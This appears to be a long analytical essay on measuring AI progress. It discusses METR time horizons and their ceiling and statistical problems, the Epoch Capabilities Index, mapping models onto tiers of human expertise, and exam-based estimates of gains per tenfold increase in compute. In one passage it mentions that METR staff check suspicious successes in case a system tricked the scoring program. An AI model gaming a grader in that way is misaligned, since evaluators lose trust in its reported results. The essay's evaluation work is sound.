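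*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) singles out this gain as large and important in a release where scores on some other benchmarks barely moved. But results depend heavily on which projects a test includes. On GDPval, a set of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations, professional graders rated the best model of 2025 as good as or better than the human experts in just under half of cases. The best agent that year scored 2.5 percent on the Remote Labor Index.

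Models still have plenty of room to improve on some kinds of work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. But this room for improvement is below the level of a competent professional. An agent gets the same credit on the Remote Labor Index for matching the freelancer as for doing far better, so one that matched the freelancer on every project would score 100 percent, and the index could not measure any further improvement.

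## Does measuring difficulty by human working time remove the ceiling?

METR, the research organisation that pays programmers to do timed tasks, reports its main measure in hours, which have no upper limit, unlike a percentage score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, the 50 percent time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system has a 50 percent chance of completing. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

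The calculation doesn't include the AI's own working time. On the tasks they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### From timed people to a horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, they work as fast as they can, and a program checks the result. About four people usually attempt each task. METR leaves out the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

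These people start each task with no prior knowledge of the project, as a new employee or freelancer would. Someone who already knew the project would often be faster, so a "two-hour task" may take the person who would normally do it less than two hours.

METR then runs the AI system on every task six times, and staff check suspicious successes in case the system tricked the scoring program. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. It has the same shape as the item response curve, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty:

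ln(P / (1 − P)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here P is the chance of success and t is the task's length in human time. The number a reflects the system's ability, and b measures how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which P is 50 percent. The odds are even at that length, so the left side is zero and t = 2^(a/b).

If b is 0.69, for example, each doubling of a task's length halves the odds of success. A system with that slope and a four-hour horizon would perform as follows.

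| Task length in human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The same curve gives an 80 percent horizon, which is one hour here, and METR reports both. It doesn't report a 99 percent horizon because that would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken ones could change the result.

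A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50 percent horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

This method seemed to avoid the need to replace each test with a harder one once systems reached the top score, because a number of hours, unlike a percentage, has no maximum. METR could put GPT-2, which managed tasks that take people a few seconds, on the same scale as the models of 2025, which managed tasks that take an hour or more. When the tasks became too easy, METR could add longer ones without starting a new scale. The trend was also steady, with the longest horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

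Making the tasks longer is harder than it sounds, though. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them all in an hour. METR wants tasks that are hard to split up, such as debugging a complex system where every fix reveals a new problem.

### The long tasks ran out

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded its task suite from 170 tasks to 228. Only 31 of them took eight hours or more, and very few took over 16. METR had measured human times for just five of those 31 and estimated the rest. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes the suite as already nearly saturated.

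Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to filling it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the model's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR first published 14.5 hours, then in March corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The interval matters more than the correction, because its two ends are about 16 months of progress apart at the rate METR estimated, with horizons doubling every 131 days since 2023.

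Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally but does take the results on individual tasks seriously. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably.

In May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. That interval lies entirely inside the one for Opus 4.6, and neither estimate is precise enough to show how much Mythos improved on Opus 4.6. The overlap doesn't mean the two models are equally able, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and both models did the same ones.

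The flattening that makes ordinary tests useless near the top also happens here. Two systems with the slope from the table above and horizons of 32 and 64 hours would succeed on 16-hour tasks 67 and 80 percent of the time. If the suite had five such tasks, the better system would solve less than one more on average, even though its horizon is twice as long.

Running each task more often doesn't help much, because an AI usually gets the same result each time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that 83 percent of sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures. They would have expected about 60 percent if the runs had been independent.

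More long tasks would narrow the intervals, but skilled programmers would have to attempt them. One attempt at a 160-hour task takes four weeks and costs at least $8,000 at METR's rates, so four attempts at each of 20 such tasks would cost at least $640,000. Failed attempts would not count toward the average.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured time horizons and how fast they appear to grow. When METR moved to the new suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent, to 214 minutes, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, to 3.6 minutes. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The two suites share most of their tasks, so a completely new selection could have changed the figures more.

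### What an hour of human time measures

METR's calculation treats the human times as exact. If one person finishes a task in five hours and three others give up, it goes into the data as a five-hour task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to see how much this matters. Taking failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

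The doubling time changed much less, by under 10 percent in every version. That makes sense because an error that lengthens all the human times by the same factor also lengthens every model's horizon by that factor, so the growth rate doesn't change.

An error that grows with task length would be a bigger problem, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test for one. If stronger programmers do the harder tasks, they will finish sooner than typical programmers would, and those tasks will look shorter than they are. The estimated horizons of the best AI systems would then be too low, and the true trend would be faster than the published one.

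Human time could also be perfectly accurate and still be a poor guide to how hard a task is for an AI. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians, tested this on METR's results for 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty from which systems solved it, and replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve:

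difficulty = f(log₂(t)) + variation between tasks

The function f could rise quickly or slowly but could not fall. It was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI, tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult than tasks that take them two minutes. Raising an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

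To check that the curve wasn't fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian left out some groups of tasks and predicted the results on them. The curve predicted better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures of accuracy, although for most systems the difference was too small to be sure of. The choice between them mattered most for models of GPT-4's generation, whose horizons fell in the flat stretch. For the strongest systems, the two methods give nearly the same results, so this criticism barely changes the recent figures.

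The relationship between human time and AI difficulty matters more for any attempt to extend the scale. The longest tasks take humans about 30 hours, and there is no reason to assume the relationship stays the same beyond that. If week-long and month-long tasks turn out to be almost equally difficult for AI, as in the earlier flat stretch, a small improvement would carry a system from one to the other, and the chart would show a huge leap. If difficulty rises more steeply instead, real progress would look like a slowdown.

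Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each system's ability directly, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons and matched them more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where the hours on its axis are misleading. But this reading gives up the main attraction of time horizons, which is that they use a unit everyone understands.

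### Different work, different horizons

The link between human time and AI success is strong for METR's software tasks, but METR found it weak for tasks that involve understanding videos. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) calculates horizons for a set of mathematical programming puzzles and treats these horizons as summaries of one benchmark, not as fixed properties of a model.

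Horizons on real work seem to be much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons extrapolated from the models' scores on other benchmarks. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a good reason not to treat a 16-hour horizon as two days of office work. It is weaker evidence against METR's own measurements, because METR didn't measure the long horizons in the comparison and has always said that its tasks are cleaner than most real jobs.

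On some jobs, AI agents have done much better than their measured horizons would suggest. Cotra points to agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, though the results were imperfect. These jobs came with unusually precise specifications, and Cotra guesses that agents already had horizons above 100 hours on such work in March 2026. A single model can evidently have horizons of minutes, hours or weeks, depending on how clearly someone has defined the work.

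### The November 2026 update

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR found that some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. METR also added more open-ended work and some much longer tasks, for which the human times are estimates.

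Estimated times can extend the scale to tasks longer than anyone would pay to time, but they also introduce new errors, because the people estimating haven't done the tasks. If estimates were about right for short tasks but double the true time for long ones, the newest systems' horizons would be twice as long as they should be, and progress would look faster than it was.

A cheaper alternative is to estimate human times from AI results. *BRIDGE* (2026) places tasks on a difficulty scale according to how well models do on them, calibrates the scale with known human times, and uses it to predict the missing ones. This removes the need for a new human study for every benchmark. However, it relies on a stable link between human time and AI difficulty, and Nguyen and Fithian found that link to be uneven. For tasks longer than any in the calibration data, the predicted times are extrapolations.

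The update also covers work that depends on judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR researchers scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile unless a design can pass the bar without being useful. Even by the more favorable account, models were much less impressive here than on long programming tasks.

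The way developers train models may explain part of this gap. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a program can check the answer. Programs can check all of METR's original tasks, so the time horizons measured on them may be growing faster than models' ability at work that is harder to grade. OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite.

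Models can still improve a lot on judgment tasks, but these tasks don't extend the time scale. The score a researcher gives an evaluation design depends on how well that researcher can recognise a good one. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Tasks that no person can finish

Even with unlimited money, METR could only time people on tasks that people can complete. If four mathematicians try a problem and all fail, there are no successful times to average, and they might still fail if given another year. Estimates don't help much either. A programmer can guess how long a large project would take because programmers have finished similar projects, but nobody has that kind of experience with a problem that no one has solved.

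Cotra raises a different problem that starts well before that point. One person can write a simple browser game in a day, and splitting the work would probably slow it down because the parts keep affecting each other. A month-long project divides into pieces fairly well, and a project that takes years of work nearly always does. So perhaps very few year-long projects are single tasks in the way that fixing a particular bug is a single hour-long task.

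If that is right, an AI system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of almost any size, with some copies planning and dividing the work and others doing the pieces. Its horizon could then go from 80 hours to many thousands with hardly any further gain in ability. Cotra doubts this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task, but thinks it could go surprisingly far in software.

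One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring how long a task would take a large team instead of one person. Then a project that is merely big would no longer count as extremely hard, because a team could finish it quickly. But this measure can't assign a time to a problem that no team can solve.

The horizon can also lack a finite value even when people can finish every task in the suite. Nguyen and Fithian define it as the point where a system's success curve crosses 50 percent, which requires success to fall as tasks get longer. A system that succeeded on 90 percent of tasks at every length would never reach that point. In METR's formula, b would be zero and a/b would have no finite value. An "infinite" horizon would mean only that the time people take on a task no longer predicted whether the system would fail it, not that the system's ability was unlimited, since it would still fail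 one task in ten.

Two systems with very different success rates could both lack a finite 50 percent horizon, for example if one succeeded on 60 percent of tasks at every length and the other on 95 percent. The 80 percent horizon would show which was better, but not by how much. A third system might also succeed on 95 percent of the tasks, but finish each one in a minute and write far better software than any person. It would get the same result as the second, because METR's scoring, like the Remote Labor Index's, gives no extra credit for better work.

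## Can many tests be joined into one scale that does not run out?

Every test covers a limited range of ability, but the ranges overlap. A model that scores high on one test may score low on the next, and the two scores show roughly how much harder the second test is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses these overlaps to put models and benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI, which did this work with Google DeepMind, publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

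The method applies the item response curve to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Each model has one number for its ability. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the ability needed to score 50 percent, and a slope, which is how sharply the score rises with ability. The slope is steep when the questions are all about equally hard. A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that most closely reproduce all the known scores at once.

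### Three models and two tests

Suppose three models take two tests, both with a slope of 1.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not taken | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | 98% | 73% | 4 |

The scale needs a zero, so we can set the easy test's difficulty at 0. Model A scored 50 percent on it, so A's ability is also 0. Model B scored 88 percent, which puts B two units higher, at 2. On the hard test, B scored 27 percent, which puts B one unit below the test's difficulty, so that difficulty is 3. Model C scored 73 percent, which puts C one unit above it, at 4. A and C are therefore four units apart, even though C scored almost 100 percent on the only test they both took.

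Now suppose a new model, D, gets everything right on both tests. Its ability could be 10 or 100, because the formula predicts almost 100 percent on both tests either way. The best fit would be an infinite ability. Ho and colleagues include a small penalty for large values to keep the answer finite, but D's place on the scale would then depend mostly on the size of the penalty. Ten more easy tests wouldn't help, because measuring D's ability requires a test that it partly fails.

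A harder third test only helps if it overlaps with the others. If C scores 27 percent on it and D scores 73 percent, the test is at 5 and D is at 6. But if C scores nothing and D scores 50 percent, D is far ahead by an unknown amount, because any gap of more than about five units would produce those scores. The ECI formula has no maximum value, as Epoch AI points out, but in practice the top of the scale depends on having at least one test on which the best models don't yet get full marks, and on some models scoring in the middle range on both that test and an older one.

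The size of the gap between B and C also depends on the assumption that the tests have equal slopes. If the hard test had a slope of 2, the same scores of 27 and 73 percent would still put C ahead of B, but by one unit instead of two. The easy test could in principle settle this, because C should score 95 percent on it if the gap is one unit and 98 percent if the gap is two. But a few wrong answer keys would be enough to hide that difference.

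### From the toy case to the real index

Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The newest benchmarks were the hardest to place on the scale because few models had done well on them yet. Ho and colleagues think the method makes these benchmarks look harder than they are.

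Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model an ECI. It also publishes separate versions for fields such as mathematics, which require a model to score between 5 and 95 percent on at least two benchmarks. The second rule addresses model D's problem, since a model that scored above 95 percent on every mathematics benchmark would get no mathematics score.

One number can't fully describe a model. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, than their overall ability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photo was taken. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Still, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81 percent of the variation on average.

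### How fast the index has risen

The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does halving them all and doubling the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets two points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model at 150 is not 15 percent better than one at 130, just as 23 degrees Celsius is not 15 percent hotter than 20.

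In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then the highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI calculated each rate by drawing a line through the models that set a record when they came out, 13 with reasoning and 10 without.

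In November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter, The Epoch Brief, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The September trend line had projected about 168 for that week, with a 90 percent prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend, but its score was still just inside the interval. One model is not enough to show that progress has sped up again.

The estimates also get less precise towards the top of the scale. The 90 percent interval is about three points wide for o3, from April 2025, and more than six for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026. This is partly because Epoch AI fixes the scale at GPT-5, and errors grow with distance from it. The wide intervals make the leading models hard to rank. In the September data, Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were all within 1.5 points of each other.

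A model's score also depends on who fits the scale. Anthropic has its own version of the index, on which Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and an internal model 186.3, according to Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*. The 179.4 can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's 174.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the change of pace in 2024 was real. It compared eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well the curve predicted the later data, and repeated the test as more data came in. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best overall, although some smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep as the other.

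The report found this acceleration in three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale) and an index of mathematics tests. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

The fourth measure, a set of machine learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on working under such limits. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration.

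### Putting people on the scale

An ECI of 174 means little to anyone who hasn't used models with similar scores. One remedy is to enter people's scores into the same calculation, treating each group of people as another model. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* did this with published human baselines. GPT-5 scored 2.81 on its scale, which uses the small units of the original paper.

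| Group | Who is in it | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Average Human | Crowd workers and other ordinary volunteers | 0.55 |
| Skilled Generalist | Highly educated people from outside the field | 1.54 |
| Domain Expert | Specialists in the field, usually with doctorates | 2.54 |
| Committee of Domain Experts | Specialists answering as a team or by majority vote | 2.97 |
| Top Performer | Exceptional individual test-takers | 4.53 |

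This sensible order appeared only after the lab removed eight benchmarks that people find easy and AI systems have found hard, such as ARC-AGI. With those included, the average human ranked above the experts. Ordinary volunteers had mostly taken the puzzles, which count as very hard because models failed them. The specialists had mostly taken science exams and were never given the puzzles, so their scores did not reflect that they would solve them too.

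The top tier, "Top Performer", is the weakest part of the scale. It rests on only two scores, from people with different skills. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90 percent on a set of competition problems, and a top player scored 90 percent on GeoBench, which tests recognising places from photos. The curve is also flattening at 90 percent, so a small change in score corresponds to a large change on the scale. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 90 to 95 percent is worth 0.75 units, three quarters of the distance between the Skilled Generalist and the Domain Expert.

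The lab projected that AI would reach the Top Performer around October 2027, with a 95 percent confidence interval from May 2027 to March 2028. This interval is much too narrow because it leaves out uncertainty about where the Top Performer belongs on the scale, which is probably the largest uncertainty in the forecast.

A September 2026 extension of this work replaced the single ability with four: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work (long tasks done with tools) and older question-and-answer tests. Each benchmark draws on these abilities in different proportions, so a group of people can be strong at puzzles and weak at chemistry. The model includes nine human tiers, from average people to committees of specialists, including two for high-school students.

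The leading AI models are 85 to 95 percent likely to be above all nine tiers on scientific knowledge. In one chemistry test, specialists scored 43 percent and the best AI model 81 percent. These tests reward knowing facts from across a whole field, which is only part of what scientists do. On abstract puzzles, the leading models were probably better than the average person but below the expert tiers. That comparison may be out of date, since it was made before GPT-6 Astra came close to the maximum score on ARC-AGI-3.

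Allowing four abilities makes the calculation more realistic, but it needs far more data than exist. Only 6 percent of the table of scores is filled, so the model estimates four abilities for each test-taker from about six scores on average. Its results varied from run to run until its makers added two assumptions. One was that specialists are at least as good as generalists at everything, and committees at least as good as their members. The other was that each new release in a family of AI models probably improves on the last.

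Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently from the other six. In the six, AI agents were just reaching the Skilled Generalist tier on agentic work in late summer 2026, while in the four they were about to pass every human tier. The four runs also placed the best AI models below the average person on abstract puzzles. Both sets of placements fit the known scores equally well, so choosing between them would take new measurements of people.

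### Above the highest human tier

A score between two human tiers is easy to interpret. A model at 2 on the lab's first scale does better on these tests than a typical generalist but worse than a typical specialist. A model at 6 would be about 1.5 units above the Top Performer. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, its odds of a right answer would be about 4.5 times the Top Performer's. The formula gives no further information about the model's ability, because there is no group of people at 6 whose work would show what that much ability looks like.

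New benchmarks can extend the scale upwards without adding information about how models compare with people. Suppose a test contains problems that no person can solve but whose answers a program can check. If the best AI models score between 20 and 70 percent, the calculation can place both the test and the models on the scale. The human groups would all score zero, which shows only that they are far below the test. The scale could still compare models with each other, but a claim such as "twice as far above the generalist as the best expert is" would depend entirely on the assumed curve and on two scores of 90 percent.

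Better human data would make the top tier more reliable. If several hundred top specialists took tests they found hard, with plenty of time and good pay, the tier would at least describe real people, and the spread of their scores would show how far the best are from the merely excellent. But this would only establish where the human part of the scale ends.

### Are the steps the same size?

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a ten-point gain should be equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. Statisticians call a scale with equal steps an interval scale, and any claim about how fast AI is improving, or whether it is speeding up, needs one. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no measure of AI ability is an interval scale. A higher score is still decent evidence that one model is better than another,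 but it doesn't show how much better.

The size of the steps on the ECI depends on the assumed curve. Under the logistic formula, a rise from 27 to 50 percent on a benchmark counts as one unit, and a rise from 50 to 88 percent counts as two. A straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent fits the benchmark data just as well and would give different steps. IQ has the same weakness. Traditional IQ tests rank people and then spread the ranks over a bell curve, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 by definition.

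Lewis concedes that the choice of curve makes little difference overall. Even replacing every model's ECI with its rank barely changes the chart, with a correlation of about 0.97. The more serious worry is that the tests change along with the models.

Schools have a similar problem when they try to follow children's progress from one age to the next. Ten-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds can't usefully sit the same exam, so testers join a series of exams through questions that neighbouring age groups share. Depending on the method used to join them, children seem to learn either faster or slower as they get older, and there is little evidence to show which is right. The ECI tries to join tests in a similar way with about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, whereas a school test may have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils.

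Lewis thinks this could explain some or all of the acceleration in 2024. Many new benchmarks arrived around the same time as reasoning models, and most of them tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which the new models were best at. The models' overall scores could therefore have jumped partly because the mix of tests had changed.

The benchmarks' slopes fit this explanation. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards are on average about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, so the same gain in ability raises their scores more. METR's task suite has a similar join between very short tasks and longer ones, and the time horizon trend bends at about the point where models move from one to the other. If Lewis is right, the ECI and the time horizon don't independently confirm the acceleration, because both started testing reasoning at about the time models learned to do it.

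Lewis acknowledges that none of this proves the acceleration is an illusion. The newer benchmarks may be steeper, in which case the calculation already accounts for that and the faster trend is real. WeirdML doesn't settle the question either, because Lewis's explanation and Epoch AI's explanation about training both predict no acceleration on a single benchmark with no join in it.

The clearest case for Lewis's argument is the update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which was an improvement on two respected measures, but by very different amounts. Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks later, had one of 719 minutes. If ability is proportional to the time horizon, the update was a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On the ECI, the same update raised the score by five points, from 150 to 155, or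 about four months of progress at the recent rate.

Lewis suspects that the ECI is closer to the truth here, because the time people need seems to grow exponentially with a task's difficulty. A child still learning multiplication may take a minute on a problem that an adult does in a second, but few people would say the adult is sixty times better at mathematics. This argument relies on intuition, though, and the ECI doesn't always match intuition. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 may be double GPT-4's lead over GPT-3, although many users were more impressed by the earlier advance.

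Even a perfect set of benchmarks wouldn't fully solve the problem. If every test had the same slope, a unit of ability would multiply the odds of a right answer by the same amount everywhere. The scale would then have equal steps, but only in the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly. Someone who doubles their odds on a mathematics exam hasn't necessarily become twice as good at mathematics, and their improvement isn't necessarily comparable with someone else's in chemistry.

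### What a scale can still predict

A scale without equal steps can still be useful if it predicts something people care about. Ho and colleagues tested this with METR's time horizons. They took about 60 percent of the models that had both an ability score and a time horizon, fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of the horizon, and used the line to predict the horizons of the rest. Ability on the joint scale explained 85 percent of the variation. The median single benchmark with enough data explained 62 percent. FrontierMath alone explained 97 percent, but only about ten models had taken it.

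This gives a point on the ECI a practical meaning. When the index came out, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the index rose five points and the horizon rose about 2.5-fold, which fits fairly well. A reader who replied to Lewis described this as normal engineering practice, which means listing what can be measured and which outcomes matter, building a model that connects them, and checking regularly that it still works.

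The index predicts results on other tests better than it predicts performance at work. The two models at the top of the ECI in November 2026 were among the six that fell short in Hong's trial of office work. The index closely matches METR's results, but this may be partly because they test similar things, since METR's tasks and many of the index's benchmarks are mostly programming.

The reply also contradicts Lewis less than it seems to. If someone stretched the top half of the ECI to twice its length, the new scale would predict time horizons just as well once the fitted line was adjusted to match. Successful predictions inside the measured range therefore can't show which version has equal steps. The choice matters when someone extrapolates beyond that range. Ho and colleagues project an ability of about 4.4 by October 2028, which their formula converts to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with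 an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. A straight line through the same models on the stretched scale would give a different forecast.

On Lewis's view, we can fairly say that GPT-5 is better than GPT-4, and probably also that the gap between them is larger than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, since people can often tell a big difference from a small one without measuring it. But we can't fairly say that AI progress has doubled in speed. Someone who judges the ECI by its predictions can also use the rate of 14 points a year to forecast how scores will rise on benchmarks like today's, and can drop it when the forecasts start to fail.

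Temperature measurement once had a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol expand in slightly different ways, so early thermometers gave different sizes for a degree. Scientists took a long time to settle the matter, using theory and better instruments to refine each other. Lewis thinks AI measurement could follow the same path but has further to go, partly because it has few fixed points like the freezing and boiling of water. The human tiers are the nearest equivalent, and they stop at the Top Performer.

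## How much human ability has each tenfold increase in compute added so far?

From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, AI systems gained roughly one human standard deviation (SD) of ability for each tenfold increase in effective compute. This is the main evidence behind the June 2025 guess by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that each tenfold increase adds 1.2 SDs. The calculation divides the gain in ability by the growth in effective compute. Measuring the gain in ability requires an exam that many people have taken, and estimates of the growth in compute are mostly guesswork because AI companies rarely publish the figures.

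### One exam, step by step

The LSAT is the entrance exam for American law schools. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) puts GPT-3.5 at about the 40th percentile of test takers and a text-only version of GPT-4 at about the 83rd. GPT-4 scored higher with image input, but GPT-3.5 couldn't process images, so Greenblatt uses the text-only scores.

On a normal curve, the 40th percentile is 0.25 SDs below the median and the 83rd is 0.95 SDs above it, so the gain is 1.2 SDs. Greenblatt guesses that GPT-3.5 was about as good as an efficiently trained model with 10 to 30 times less compute than GPT-4, or 1 to 1.5 OOMs less. That would imply a gain of 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM.

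| Exam | GPT-3.5 percentile | GPT-4 percentile | Gain in SDs | SDs per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 40th | 83rd | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| SAT, average of two parts | 87th and 70th | 93rd and 89th | 0.5 | 0.35 to 0.5 |
| GRE quantitative | 25th | 62nd | 1.0 | 0.65 to 1.0 |
| GRE verbal | 63rd | 96th | 1.4 | 0.95 to 1.4 |
| AP calculus | 0th to 7th | 43rd to 59th | 1.9 | 1.3 to 1.9 |

The SAT and GRE are American admissions tests for university and graduate school, and AP exams cover advanced high-school courses. The five gains average 1.2 standard deviations (SDs). That works out to 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per tenfold increase in compute, which Greenblatt rounds to about 1 "with big error bars".

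The calculus figure is the least reliable of the five. AP exams are graded from 1 to 5, so each grade covers a wide band of percentiles. GPT-3.5 got a 1, which places it anywhere in the bottom 7 percent of students. The gain was therefore at least 1.3 SDs, but it has no upper limit because the 0th percentile is infinitely many SDs below the mean. The 1.9 is close to the gain between the midpoints of the two bands.

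Gains on other exams in the same report vary widely. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored at the 54th percentile on the GRE writing test, so there was no gain. On the semifinal of the American biology olympiad, GPT-3.5 scored at about the 32nd percentile and GPT-4 at the 99th or above, a gain of at least about 2.8 SDs. An average of about 1 therefore depends a good deal on which exams it includes.

### Who sits the exam

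The gain was also much larger on the bar exam, which Greenblatt leaves out. OpenAI put GPT-3.5 at about the 10th percentile and GPT-4 at about the 90th, a difference of 2.6 SDs.

Later analysis cut GPT-4's bar exam result from the 90th percentile to about the 69th. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced the higher figure to percentiles from a February sitting in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, so they are easier to beat. The researchers behind the original result rejected this conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Martínez also recalculated GPT-3.5's percentile, and with both models corrected, the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 hardly changes.

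| Comparison group | GPT-3.5 percentile | GPT-4 percentile | Gain in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's figures | 10th | 90th | 2.6 |
| Everyone who sat the July exam | 1st | 68th | 2.8 |
| People sitting it for the first time | 2nd | 62nd | 2.4 |
| People who passed | 0th | 45th to 48th | No finite value |

The re-analysis matters a lot for whether GPT-4 was as good as a lawyer, but it has little effect on the number of standard deviations gained per tenfold increase in compute. The last row has no finite value because GPT-3.5 failed the exam and everyone in that row's comparison group passed it.

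Comparing AI with a narrower group of people can make the gain larger still. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 got 51 percent of the questions right on the 2021 exam for American plastic surgeons in training, and GPT-4 got 78 percent. That moved the AI from the 3rd percentile to the 97th among 1,255 trainees, a gain of 3.8 SDs. The SD of the trainees' scores must have been only about seven percentage points. If their scores had been twice as spread out, the same 27-point improvement would have counted as 1.9 SDs.

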